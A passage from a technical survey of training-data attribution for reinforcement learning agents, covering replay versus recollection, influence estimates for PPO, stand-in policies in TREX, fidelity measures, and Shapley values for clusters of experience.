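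The penalty accounts for about three quarters of the shift, but the decision doesn't depend on it. A developer who knew only one of these facts could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the effect of a smaller penalty.

The same search covered the 47 decisions mentioned earlier. In 46 of them, deleting or neutralising a small group of mishaps made the car choose the failing policy's action. In 29 of the 46, those mishaps were earlier attempts at B in the same state. In another 15, they had happened in the state B leads to, so the car had learned to avoid B from mishaps one step later.

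### How far to trust the driving results

Deleting the same number of other mishaps, chosen at random elsewhere in the log, never changed a decision. This is a weak test for a table, since updates to unrelated entries rarely matter. Removing unpunished experiences of B in the same state was a harder test, and it changed the car's choice in 6 of the 26 decisions where such experiences existed. Those 6 decisions depended on uneventful driving as well as on mishaps.

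Irfan and colleagues also let the failing policy drive up to the explained decision and then handed control to the fully trained car. It reached the goal in three of nine valid cases, while a car trained without the responsible mishaps failed in all nine. In the six cases where the fully trained car failed, it had taken control only one to four decisions before leaving the road, which is less than a second. The three successes are good evidence, though from a small sample, that the mishaps can affect driving as well as the numbers in the table.

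The explained situations are also unusual for the fully trained car, which passed through the state being explained in only 38 of 140 cases. The explanations mostly describe what the car would do in trouble it normally avoids.

The comparison of whole policies has a larger gap. SKIP drops 22% of the updates in the full task, and nobody tested whether removing 22% of the ordinary updates would be just as harmful. NEUTRALIZE keeps every update, so a shortage of updates can't explain its 40 failures. But it changes many rewards, and the matching control would add similar amounts to the rewards of randomly chosen ordinary steps. This matters because many of the car's choices are close. On a set of test drives, the median difference between its two best actions was 0.009 points, so even a small disturbance could change many decisions. In 5 of the 47 explained decisions the car had never tried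 the action it chose, and 4 were exact ties that it settled by the order of the actions in the table.

Each stage was trained only once, so the 40 starting positions test one table. Another training run might have produced a table that depends on its mishaps differently. With a neural network instead of a table, randomness in training would also affect the rerun.

### Replay and recollection

Both edits leave the rest of the log unchanged, but on the road the later episodes would have been different. Without the accident in episode 435, the car would have kept valuing straight and throttle at about 41.65, more than braking. It would probably have tried that action again in the same state, and quite possibly left the road in a later episode. A car that never had the accident in episode 435 might therefore still brake in the junction now. Irfan and colleagues acknowledge that their replays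 show the effect of editing a fixed log, not of retraining.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) separates the two questions. *Replay* trains the altered learner on the same later data. *Recollection* keeps everything fixed up to and including the event, removes the event's effect on the learner, and lets the altered learner collect new data from then on. Because the new data depend on chance, the result is an average over everything that could happen after the event.

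Two rounds are enough for the answers to differ. Imagine a learner that chooses between two slot machines, arm 1 and arm 0, and let p be its probability of choosing arm 1. (Researchers call such problems bandits.) If it pulls arm 1 and gets a reward R, it changes p by the rule

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \text{logit}(p) + \frac{\eta\, w R}{p}$$

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)) and η is the learning rate. After pulling arm 0, it subtracts ηwR/(1 − p) instead. The weight w is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the effect of that round. Dividing by the probability means that the learner reacts more strongly to a reward from an arm it seldom chooses.

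Suppose both arms always give 1 point and p starts at 0.25. In round one the learner happens to pull arm 1, and with a learning rate of η = 0.275 the reward raises p to 0.5. In round two the learning rate rises to 1.5. We want to know how the first reward affected the learner's final preference for arm 1.

| Arm pulled in round two | Chance of this, normal learner | Final p, normal learner | Chance of this, first reward removed | Final p, first reward removed |
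|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.50 | 0.953 | 0.25 | 0.993 |
| Arm 0 | 0.50 | 0.047 | 0.75 | 0.043 |

Under replay, the second pull stays as it was. If that pull was arm 1, removing the first reward raises the final p from 0.953 to 0.993, because the altered learner gave arm 1 a lower probability and so makes a larger update when arm 1 is rewarded. If it was arm 0, the final p falls slightly. On average, removing the first reward raises p by 0.018, as though rewarding the learner for pulling arm 1 had made it less likely to pull arm 1 again.

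Under recollection, the altered learner makes its own second choice and pulls arm 0 three times out of four. Its average final p is 0.25 × 0.993 + 0.75 × 0.043 = 0.28, compared with 0.50 for the normal learner. Removing the first reward lowers p by 0.22, so the reward did encourage the learner to pull arm 1, as expected.

This is a simplified version of the example with which Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs. The proof concerns a slight change in the weight w, and arm 0 pays almost always instead of always. (The paper also offers an informal explanation in which the first pull earns nothing. That doesn't fit this learner, because a reward of zero makes the whole update zero.)

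For slight changes in the weight, the relation between the two effects is

$$\text{recollection effect} = \text{average replay effect} + \sum_c \dot Q(c)\, F(c)$$

Here c ranges over everything that could happen after the event, F(c) is the final result in each case, and Q̇(c) is the rate at which the probability of c changes with the weight. The same split applies to the complete removal in the example, where the average replay effect is +0.018 and the change in which arm the learner pulls contributes −0.237, for a total of −0.219.

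### What a log can't reveal

Rege proves that it is impossible in general to work out the missing term by replaying more logs, even for someone who knows how likely each later course of events was and how the altered learner would end up after it.

The proof uses a learner whose internal state after round one is 0, or −1 if we remove the event in that round. In round two the environment produces a 1 or a 0, which is the final result. The probability of a 1 is 1/(1 + e<sup>−γs</sup>), where s is the learner's state and γ is a property of the environment. For the normal learner s is 0, so the probability is one half whatever γ is. Replays don't help either, because a log that contains a 1 always ends in 1. But if we remove the event, the probability of a 1 falls to 12% when γ is 2 and rises to 88% when γ is −2. Removing the event therefore has opposite effects in two environments whose logs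 look exactly alike.

This case is difficult because the environment reacts to the learner's state in an unknown way. In most simulators, an agent affects the world only through its actions, so the logs contain enough information if one knows the learning rule and the policy's probabilities. One can then weight each log by the altered learner's probability of taking the logged actions, divided by the original learner's probability. In the bandit, logs with arm 1 in round two get a weight of 0.5 (0.25/0.50) and logs with arm 0 get a weight of 1.5 (0.75/0.50), which gives the correct average of 0.28.

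This works poorly for long training runs, because the ratios multiply. If the altered learner is 1% more likely to take each of 1,000 recorded actions, the log gets a weight of about 21,000, and a few such logs would dominate the average. It also fails if the altered learner might do something that the original never did, since no log covers that case.

### When replay is enough

If the later data don't depend on the learner, the extra term is zero and recollection gives the same answer as average replay. Offline reinforcement learning meets this condition because the new policy never acts during training. The phrase "retrained without this cluster" therefore has only one meaning with respect to data collection in the grid, Seaquest and HalfCheetah experiments.

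The result still applies only to the policy trained on the recorded data. If another agent recorded the data while it was learning, an early accident may also have influenced the later recordings, and deleting the record of the accident does not remove that influence.

Replay is also nearly right when the learner changes slowly. Rege shows that, in the bandit, the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as both arms keep a reasonable probability. If we lower the learning rate in round two from 1.5 to 0.1, removing the first reward now lowers the final p under both methods, by 0.22 under replay and 0.25 under recollection.

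However, the guarantee weakens as training gets longer. Its upper limit on the gap grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds, so halving the learning rate and training for twice as long leaves the limit unchanged. The actual gap may be much smaller than this worst-case limit.

### Agents that gather their own data

Many agents store past steps in a replay buffer and keep learning from it while they add to it. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies leave-one-out retraining to individual steps in an agent's final buffer. This is a replay question, because the other steps stay in the buffer even though the agent might never have reached them without the removed one.

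Even so, retraining for every step is impractical. The buffer grows by one step per update, so the total number of updates rises with the square of the length of training. Hiraoka and colleagues estimate that this would take about 462 days for a simulated humanoid. Their alternative, which takes about one day, assigns each step a random half of the network, and only that half learns from the step. To estimate how the agent would perform without the step, they switch to the other half. As a check, they compared how well the two halves fitted each step. The half that had learned from the step fitted it better for over 90% of steps when estimating action values and for over 70% when choosing actions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent has to learn in this way from the beginning, so the method can't explain an agent that someone else has already trained.

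A further problem with replay is that neural networks can learn poorly from actions they did not choose. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment in which pairs of identical networks learned Atari games from the same stream of data, but only one network in each pair chose the actions. The passive one generally failed to learn properly. After 100 million steps, the two rated different actions highest in more than 75% of states on average across 57 games. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some action values, and the errors grew during training. A likely reason is that the passive network, unlike the active one, cannot try the actions it overrates and correct its estimates.

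Comparing an agent that gathered its own data with one retrained on its edited log mixes two changes, the missing experience and the loss of control over data collection. A fair comparison retrains two agents on the log, one with the experience and one without it. In offline reinforcement learning, the original policy already serves as the agent trained with the experience, because it too learned passively from logged data.

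Another way to avoid the problem is to explain a shorter period of training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains in rounds. In each round, it collects a new batch of records with the current policy, then trains the policy on that fixed batch. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore attributes the changes in each round to that round's records. It compares gradients, like the faster methods that Nautiyal tested. A record gets a positive score if it pushes the network towards a certain action or a higher expected return.

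They checked the scores by deleting the records with negative scores for return and retraining from the start of the same round, which consistently improved the policy. The worst records tended to be ones where the agent had badly misjudged how good an action was, for example by crediting a move away from the goal. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies a similar filter to language models, keeping only the answers that push the model towards a set of solutions that people preferred.

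But a finished agent may owe its behaviour to a much earlier round of training. Hu and colleagues followed a simulated car as it learned to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had turned out well or another action badly, whatever the situation. Later, they came from similar situations. Once the behaviour had settled, nearly all scores were close to zero and consisted mostly of noise. Anyone who looked only at the last round would find almost no influential records, even though the car had learned to slow down from its data. The scores also don't estimate what would have happened if a record had been missing throughout training, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores lack "a clear counterfactual interpretation".

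*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the question over several rounds. It defines a record's influence as how much the final policy's score would have changed if one training step had not used the record and the agent had then continued training, collecting data anew in every later round. This removes very little, because PPO goes over each batch several times (20 in the HalfCheetah experiment) and only one of those uses is dropped.

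They estimate the effect without retraining by following how far the removal displaces the network's weights:

$$d_{\text{after}} = A\,d_{\text{before}} + B\,d_{\text{start}}$$

Here d<sub>before</sub> and d<sub>after</sub> are the displacements before and after one learning step, and d<sub>start</sub> is the displacement of the policy that gathered the round's data. The matrix A carries d<sub>before</sub> through the learning step, as a replay would. The matrix B adds the effect of gathering different data and corresponds to the extra term in Rege's formula.

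Measuring a record's effect over more rounds can change whether it appears helpful or harmful. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some records that steadied the craft looked harmful within their own round but helped the agent several rounds later.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the second term matters by removing random subsets of records, retraining with newly gathered data, and comparing the results with their estimates. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the rank correlation between estimates and results was 0.191 without the term and 0.192 with it. On HalfCheetah it was 0.218 either way. They conclude that the effect on data collection is often small enough to ignore.

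This experiment is weak support for that claim, though it may be true. A correlation of 0.2 means the estimates account for only about 4% of the variation in rank, so they could be missing much of the data-collection effect, among other things. The test also covered just two rounds, which leaves little time for a change in the data to build up. Their mathematical argument that the effect stays small over many rounds assumes a learning rate that falls in proportion to 1/h, where h is the number of the later round. Suppose the second term could add at most 1% in the first later round. With this falling rate, the limit on its total after 100 rounds is about 6%. If it could add 1% in every round, the limit would be 170%.

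On FrozenLake, a small grid with holes in the ice, the second term seemed to help. The correlation with actual retraining was 0.69 with the term and 0.46 without it, although the standard error of the lower figure was 0.16, so the difference could be due to chance. The learning rate was 50 times as high as on Ant and HalfCheetah, and Rege's analysis suggests that replay and recollection should diverge when the learning rate is high.

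## Explaining an agent whose training data are out of reach

The experiments on the grid, in Seaquest and in HalfCheetah all used the data the agent had learned from. Outsiders seldom have these data, but they can often run the agent and record what it does. They can then train a stand-in policy on all the recordings, and train each explanation policy on the recordings with one cluster removed. The steps are the same as before, but the results show which recordings influence the stand-in, not which training data influenced the agent.

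### Recordings in place of training data

The recordings show what the agent does now, which can be very different from what it learned from. On the small grid introduced earlier, an agent may learn to avoid the lava by falling into it. After that, it goes right from A to B and on to the goal every time. If we only record it then, no trajectory contains a fall, so we have no falls to remove and can't find out whether the agent's choice depends on them.

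We might also attribute the choice to the wrong data. In the Q-learning example, the agent went right at A because of a run from B to the goal that never passed through A. A stand-in that imitates the recordings goes right at A because the recorded agent did. If we remove the recordings that pass through A, the stand-in has nothing to copy there and may do something else. We would then attribute the decision to those recordings, although none of them existed when the agent learned to go right.

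A changed action therefore shows that the stand-in depends on a certain behaviour in its data, but not what the agent learned from. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, considered several limits on an outsider's access to a model. They left out the case where the training data are missing, because attribution as they define it measures the contribution of individual training examples.

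### How TREX works

In TREX, Rajapakse and colleagues used recordings in this way. Their agent takes as input a *preference*, a pair of weights that sum to 1, with one weight for each objective. At (0.75, 0.25), the first objective counts three times as much as the second. They used three simulated robots. HalfCheetah and Swimmer must balance speed against energy use, while the four-legged Ant earns one return for distance along the x-axis and another for distance along the y-axis.

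The agent they explain, which they call the expert, is a multi-objective decision transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next action from the preference and the recent states, actions and returns. It was trained on D4MORL, a dataset of recorded runs. Rajapakse and colleagues had access to this dataset, so in this case the training data weren't really out of reach. A useful test of the method, which they did not try, would be to remove clusters from D4MORL itself, retrain the expert, and see whether the results match those from the recordings of the expert.

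For each robot, they recorded the expert at the preferences (0.25, 0.75), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25). Each dataset has 25 episodes of up to 500 steps. The expert chose its own action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise, so the recordings also show how it recovers from small disturbances. They cut the episodes into 20-step pieces, each sharing five steps with the next, which gives about 800 pieces per dataset. Because of the overlap, removing a cluster does not remove all of its steps. If the pieces before and after a removed piece belong to other clusters, half of its steps stay in the data.

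K-means sorted the pieces into three to six clusters, using embeddings from the expert. Someone who can only observe the expert's actions would need a separate encoder, which Rajapakse and colleagues say would also work.

The stand-in is a smaller decision transformer trained on all the recordings for one preference. (They call it the "original policy", but it is not the agent whose behaviour they want to explain.) They measure the effect of removing cluster c on the return from objective i as

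$$\Delta R^i = \frac{R^i_{\text{stand-in}} - R^i_c}{R^i_{\text{stand-in}}}$$

where R<sup>i</sup><sub>c</sub> is the return of the policy trained without the cluster. A positive value means that the return fell. Two scores combine the changes for both objectives:

$$\Delta R(c) = \sqrt{(\Delta R^1)^2 + (\Delta R^2)^2}, \qquad \text{RAS}(c) = \left|\,w_1\,\Delta R^1 - w_2\,\Delta R^2\right|$$

The first gives the overall size of the change. The second, the Reward Attribution Score, is meant to measure the change in the trade-off, where w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> are the preference weights. This score is large when one return rises and the other falls.

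The paper's formula for the second score contains a misprint. It has ΔR<sup>1</sup> in both terms, which would make every score zero at equal preference. The published HalfCheetah scores match the unweighted difference between ΔR<sup>1</sup> and ΔR<sup>2</sup>, whereas the Swimmer scores and most of the Ant scores match the weighted formula above. Two of the Ant scores at equal preference match neither version.

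The scores therefore can't be compared between robots. The highest published score is 0.488, for a HalfCheetah cluster. With the weighted formula it would be 0.244, well below the highest scores for Ant (0.418) and Swimmer (0.363).

The unweighted version also seems to measure a trade-off better. Suppose the preference is (0.25, 0.75) and removing a cluster lowers both returns by 20%. The balance between the objectives has not changed, and the unweighted difference is zero, but the weighted score is 0.10.

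### Speed and energy in HalfCheetah

The trade-off changes most clearly in HalfCheetah at equal preference. The percentages in this table are changes relative to the stand-in, so a plus sign means a higher return.

| Policy | Speed return | Energy-saving return | Published trade-off score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | 1781 | 2129 | |
| Without cluster 0 | 2387 (+34%) | 1813 (−15%) | 0.488 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2206 (+24%) | 2004 (−6%) | 0.297 |
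| Without cluster 2 | 1273 (−29%) | 2360 (+11%) | 0.394 |

In the pieces that represent cluster 0, the robot takes small, slow hops, and in those for clusters 1 and 2 it takes longer, faster strides. As one would expect, removing cluster 0 makes the robot faster and removing cluster 2 makes it slower. In their discussion, however, Rajapakse and colleagues write that removing cluster 0 saved energy and reduced speed, and conclude that this cluster was responsible for the robot's speed. Their table and their description of the hops both show the opposite, so the statement in the discussion is probably a slip.

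Cluster 1 is harder to explain because it contains fast strides, yet removing it also made the robot faster. Its strides may be slower than those in cluster 2, so that removing them leaves a faster mixture, or the change may be due to chance in training.

Much of the result for cluster 0 might follow from imitation alone. If a policy copies its recordings and we delete the slowest ones, the remaining recordings are faster on average, and so is the policy. We could predict the new speed without retraining by averaging the speeds of the remaining recordings. Comparing that prediction with the retrained policy's speed would show how much the retraining adds.

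Two of the explanation policies also perform better than the stand-in, which is odd. At equal preference, the average of the two returns is 1955 for the stand-in, 2100 without cluster 0 and 2105 without cluster 1. Removing a third of the behaviours a policy is supposed to copy should not usually improve it. Perhaps the stand-in didn't learn very well from the full recordings.

### Comparing the stand-in with the expert

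We can use the published returns to roughly check the stand-in. Dividing the difference between the expert's return and the stand-in's by the stand-in's return puts it on the same scale as the cluster effects. The following table shows the results for the first objective at equal preference, ignoring the direction of each change.

| Robot | Expert's return | Stand-in's return | Gap | Effects of removing one cluster |
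|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1975 | 1781 | 0.11 | 0.24 to 0.34 |
| Ant | 2066 | 1713 | 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| Swimmer | 130 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.68 |

For Ant, replacing the expert with the stand-in changes the return more than removing any cluster does. The results may still describe the stand-in well, but we have little reason to apply them to the expert. The policy trained without cluster 1 is closer to the expert than the stand-in is on both objectives. The same is true of the Swimmer policy trained without cluster 2.

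For HalfCheetah, the effects are two to three times as large as the gap, so they more plausibly reflect something about the expert. Each effect still comes from a single training run, and a different seed might have changed it considerably. A gap of 20 or 30% is also larger than the "minor behavioural shifts" that Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge the imitation may introduce.

The most convincing result is for Ant at the preference (0.25, 0.75). Removing cluster 0, in which the robot moves quickly and mostly along the y-axis, lowers the y-distance return from 2385 to 939. The stand-in is within 2% of the expert on this objective. Removing cluster 2, in which the robot stands still, changes both returns by less than 1%, as expected.

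A large fall can also mean that the policy had too little varied data left to learn from. Rajapakse and colleagues raise this possibility for Ant at equal preference, where removing cluster 0 lowers both returns. They reject it because the recordings in that cluster show fast diagonal movement, which benefits both objectives, but watching the recordings can't rule out a shortage of data. Removing the same number of pieces at random and retraining would test this properly.

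### Why equal returns don't imply equal actions

Even a stand-in that earned exactly the expert's return could be a poor copy. A robot can reach the same speed with quick short steps or slow long ones, but the torques would differ at almost every moment. Conversely, two policies may agree in nearly every state and earn very different returns because one makes a single mistake that ends the run.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained simple models to imitate reinforcement learning agents and measured agreement and return. One agent had learned to land a spacecraft using deep Q-learning. A decision tree chose the same action as this agent in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, agreed with the agent in fewer states (73.0%) but earned 198.4% of its return.

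Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one. That is sensible for a model that will replace the agent, but not for one meant to explain it. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, warns against confusing these two aims. If we want to understand an agent, a copy that performs better is misleading because it hides the agent's weaknesses. The logistic regression model lands the spacecraft better than the agent does, so it can't show why the agent lands badly.

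TREX has a similar problem, because Rajapakse and colleagues kept the version of the policy with the best weighted return from each training run. Keeping the version whose actions were closest to the expert's would have given them a better stand-in.

### Measuring fidelity

*Fidelity* is how closely a copy's actions match the agent's, and it depends on the states in which we compare them. The obvious choice is states that the agent visited but the copy did not see during training. Bewley points out that we could also use the states that the copy visits, or only those relevant to a particular question, and that the measured fidelity will generally differ. A small error takes the copy to a slightly different state, where it may make a larger error, and so on. In one of his examples, where decision trees learned to imitate driving policies, the largest trees were more than 99.9% accurate on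 unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

TREX compares the returns of policies that each run on their own, so it matters whether the stand-in agrees with the expert both in the states the expert visits and in the states the stand-in reaches itself. Comparing their decisions in the expert's states tests whether the stand-in makes the same choices. Repeating the comparison in the stand-in's states shows whether it drifts into situations where the two no longer agree.

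For continuous actions such as torques, the average squared difference is hard to interpret by itself. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, suggests comparing it with the error of a simple reference model:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{copy}, \text{agent})}{D(\text{reference}, \text{agent})}$$

Here D is the average squared difference. Suppose it is 0.02 between the stand-in and the expert, and 0.10 between the expert and the reference, a policy that always applies the expert's average torques. The skill is then 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect copy and 0 would be no better than the reference. If removing a cluster changes the stand-in's torques by only 0.01, the stand-in is further from the expert than from its own explanation policy.

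In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) use a score of the same form with a different measure of distance. They had twelve language models watch hidden programs play games and write programs that would act the same way. The reference was a simple starter program. The distance was graded, so in poker a bet of 90 chips counted as close to a bet of 100. The best model's programs were 72% closer to the hidden programs than the starter was, and the weakest model's were 34% closer.

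The models could also design their own opponents to draw out informative behaviour. This helped in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, though the average gain was small for all but one model. Someone recording an agent could similarly start it in unusual situations, so that the stand-in also learns what the agent does there.

However, a stand-in can match the agent well on average but poorly in the state that someone wants explained. Burger fitted simple models to a neural network's predictions around 50 chosen inputs. The average skill was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood of an input, but only 0.26 very close to the input. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they hardly affected the overall score. Before explaining a single decision, we should check that the stand-in makes the same decision in that state. If it doesn't, its explanation policies can't explain the agent's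 choice.

A stand-in probably can't copy an agent perfectly. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that image classifiers trained to copy another classifier often made very different predictions from it, even when they were capable of matching it exactly. Agreement improved with more data, though in one case accuracy fell. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) confirmed that agreement always stayed below 100%. Anyone who can run an agent can usually record more of its behaviour. The expert in TREX ran in a simulator, so it would have been easy to improve the stand-in by collecting more than 25 episodes.

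### Policies that act alike for different reasons

High fidelity is necessary but may not be enough, because policies that act alike can still respond differently when conditions change. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to imitate the same expert taxi driver in a small simulation, using identical data and varying only the random seed. A mathematical check of every situation the networks could reach showed that 82 of them behaved identically when the task was to complete five jobs. But the importance of inputs such as the fuel level and the taxi's position varied among those 82.

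Gross and colleagues then took five policies that had behaved identically and gave them more jobs. With seven jobs, their chances of finishing were 0, 100, 0, 18 and 94%, while the expert always finished. All five policies would have scored perfectly on any fidelity test that used the original task. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) approach the same problem mathematically in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, deriving limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its behaviour alone, assuming that the agent relies on an internal model of the world.

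Removing data is a different kind of change from adding jobs, but here too a close match in outputs does not guarantee accurate estimates of the change's effect. Zhang and colleagues used substitute models to estimate how an image classifier depended on its training data. They tested the estimates by retraining the real classifier on 50 random subsets and calculating the rank correlation between the estimates and the results. A substitute with the same design as the classifier scored 0.32. A deeper version of that design scored 0.28, but a model of about the same size with a different design scored only 0.10. Training this last model to copy the classifier's outputs brought its predictions closer to the classifier's, but raised its score only to 0.11.

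This is somewhat encouraging for TREX, whose stand-ins have the same general design as the expert, though they are smaller. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that small models usually respond to changes in training data much as large ones do, but may not if they are too small. The substitutes in both of these works learned from the same kind of data as the model they represented, whereas TREX's stand-ins learned only from the expert's behaviour, so it is less certain that their dependence on data resembles the expert's.

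### Querying the agent directly

Some questions can be answered without a stand-in. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains a decision by changing the situation and observing what the agent itself does. One of its tests is a taxi game in which a state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. Two states are neighbours if they differ by a single step, such as moving the taxi by one square or choosing another destination.

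The search starts from the state in question and checks all its neighbours. It continues outward from each state where the agent takes the same action and stops at each state where the action changes. The connected states with the same action form the *robustness region*. The nearest states with a different action are the *minimal counterfactuals*, which show the smallest changes that would alter the decision.

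In one state, the taxi is on the same square as the passenger, and the trained agent picks the passenger up. The robustness region for this state has only three states, which differ only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger makes the agent drive instead. The decision therefore depends on the positions of the taxi and the passenger but not on the destination, as a pickup decision should.

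In another state, the agent drives south towards a passenger, and it would do the same in a region of 125 states. A half-trained agent wrongly drives north there, and its region contains only that state. But a larger region is not always better. For the pickup state, an untrained agent that drives into a wall has a region of nine states, while the trained agent's region has three.

Since every answer comes from the agent, the explanation has no fidelity gap. But it identifies which features of a situation affect an action, whereas TREX is about which behaviours a policy needs in its training data. Neither method can identify the experiences that taught the agent.

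The exact search also requires a deterministic policy and states made up of separate features, each with a limited number of values. HalfCheetah's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so one could search only a grid of rounded values, with an enormous number of combinations. The decision transformer in TREX also uses recent history, so one would have to vary that too. In simpler environments, Elashkin and Grumberg's search could help test a stand-in. If the smallest changes that alter a decision are the same for the agent and the stand-in, the two are more likely to act on the same features.

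## What a changed action after removal shows

Suppose that the original data are available, that enough training runs have ruled out chance, and that an agent reliably goes right with the full dataset and up without cluster 3. Rajapakse and colleagues describe the next step as "attributing the changed behaviours to the missing trajectories". The step looks obvious, but it rests on several premises:

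1. If removing a cluster leaves the action unchanged, the decision owes nothing to that cluster.
2. If removing a cluster changes the action, that cluster deserves the credit.
3. The new action shows what the agent had learned from the missing data.
4. The difference between the two actions matters.
5. The new action is the alternative that the questioner had in mind.

Each of these can be false even when the action really did change. The small Q-learning example from the beginning shows how. Its agent learned to go right at A from three experiences: a fall into the lava, a run from B to the goal, and a single step from A to B.

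### Clusters that can replace each other

Suppose the record contains two runs that pass through B to the goal, as in the earlier example of near-copies. This time the runs start in different places, so the clustering algorithm has put them in separate clusters, X and Y. A policy scores 1 if moving right is its single best action at A, and 0 otherwise.

| Clusters kept | Q(A, right) | Score |
|---|---|---|
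| X and Y | 0.325 | 1 |
| X only | 0.2 | 1 |
| Y only | 0.2 | 1 |
| Neither | −0.05 | 0 |

Leave-one-out retraining gives both X and Y an effect of 1 − 1 = 0. By the first premise, neither cluster contributed to the decision, yet the agent would not go right if both were removed. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Their usual example is two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have been fatal.

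The zeros from leave-one-out are correct, and they are useful to a developer who wants to delete a faulty recording in X, because they show that the deletion won't change this decision. But it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the agent learned nothing from X.

The problem is also common. In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) analyse a dataset of groups of interchangeable examples, where the learner needs one example from each group. Once every group has at least two members, the leave-one-out effect of every example is exactly zero. In an illustration in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), the only point with a non-zero effect is likewise the one that is alone in its cluster. Leave-one-out retraining therefore measures how rare data are as well as how useful they are. On Deshmukh and colleagues' grid, some of the decisions that no single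 removal changes may well be overdetermined.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, avoid the zeros. Imagine adding the clusters to an empty dataset one at a time, and crediting each with the change in score when it arrives. If X comes first, X gets 1 and Y gets 0. If Y comes first, it is the other way round. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so each cluster gets one half. In general, for n clusters and a score v,

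$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where S runs over every combination of the other clusters. For X, the possible combinations are nothing and Y alone, so its value is ½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = ½.

The same calculation, applied to Q(A, right) instead of the action, gives each cluster 0.1875. These values add up to the full rise of 0.375, from −0.05 to 0.325. The leave-one-out effects are 0.125 each and add up to only two thirds of the rise.

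### Clusters that matter only together

In the record with only one run from B, the agent needs both that run and the step from A to B to go right. The run gives it a reason to reach B, and the step teaches it that going right leads there. If the two are in separate clusters, removing either one changes the score from 1 to 0. Each gets full credit, so the credits for a single decision add up to 2.

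This is a problem only if we read the credits as shares of a total. A fire needs both a spark and oxygen, so removing either one would have prevented it. The second premise is therefore acceptable if it means that the decision needed this cluster, but not if it means that the cluster alone was enough to produce it.

Shapley values again give one half to each cluster, which adds up correctly but hides something important:

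| | Either cluster is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first | still right | changes |
| Remove the second | still right | changes |
| Remove both | changes | changes |
| Leave-one-out effects | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

A developer who wants to stop the agent from going right must delete both clusters in one case, but deleting either one is enough in the other. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so the developer would do better to look at the results of the removals.

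Heo and colleagues estimate such interactions without retraining. For two examples a and b, they calculate

$$\kappa(a,b) = u_a^{\top} H_f\, u_b$$

where u is an estimate of how each example shifts the model's weights, and H<sub>f</sub> describes the curvature of the error being measured. A positive result means that the examples are redundant, and a negative one that they complement each other. In a simple classifier, two similar inputs with the same label are redundant. Two similar inputs with different labels are complementary, because together they locate the boundary between the classes. By analogy, a run that turns just before the lava and a run that falls in may be more informative together than either is alone.

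Adding this term brought the estimates closer to the results of actually removing groups and retraining, on all six combinations of dataset and model tested. But the method needs a measure that varies smoothly, and whether the agent goes right does not. An experimenter would have to use something like the difference between two action values instead.

### Regions left without data

Without the run from B, the agent goes up or left. The run contains no information about going up at A, so this change doesn't show that the agent had learned from the run not to go up. The agent chooses up only because it had never tried that action, so the entry was still zero. If the entries for up and left had started at −0.1, the agent would still have gone right.

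A neural network has no such starting entries, but it also has to assign values to actions and states missing from its data, which it does by generalising from the data that remains. In Bai and Zhi's experiments, image classifiers that had seen no examples of certain classes were correct on only 0 to 5% of the test images from those classes. They assigned the other images to classes they had seen, and we couldn't use these wrong answers to work out what the missing images had looked like.

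Some offline algorithms make this worse. Batch-constrained Q-learning, for example, excludes actions that are rare in the data, so removing a cluster that contains nearly all the recordings of going right in a certain area can exclude that action there. The retrained policy then has to do something else, even if going right would still have a high estimated value.

The agent did need the cluster to go right, wherever the new action came from, and that is often all a developer needs to know. But it doesn't support the third premise, which is about what the agent learned from the data. To check that premise, an experimenter can count how many recorded steps near the state remain after the removal. If there are hardly any, the new action is mostly guesswork.

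Researchers can also alter the data without losing coverage, for instance by cancelling a penalty but keeping the event, as Irfan and colleagues did with their car. *Integrated Influence* likewise proposes perturbing examples instead of removing them. If the agent still has recordings of the area but now acts differently, the altered part of the recordings is a much more likely reason.

### Changes that hardly matter

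A policy picks the action with the highest value, however small the difference. If moving right is worth 0.700 and moving up is worth 0.699, almost any change to the data could reverse their order. The agent's decision then depends on many clusters, as many of the simulated car's choices do, but this is uninteresting because it only reflects how close the values are.

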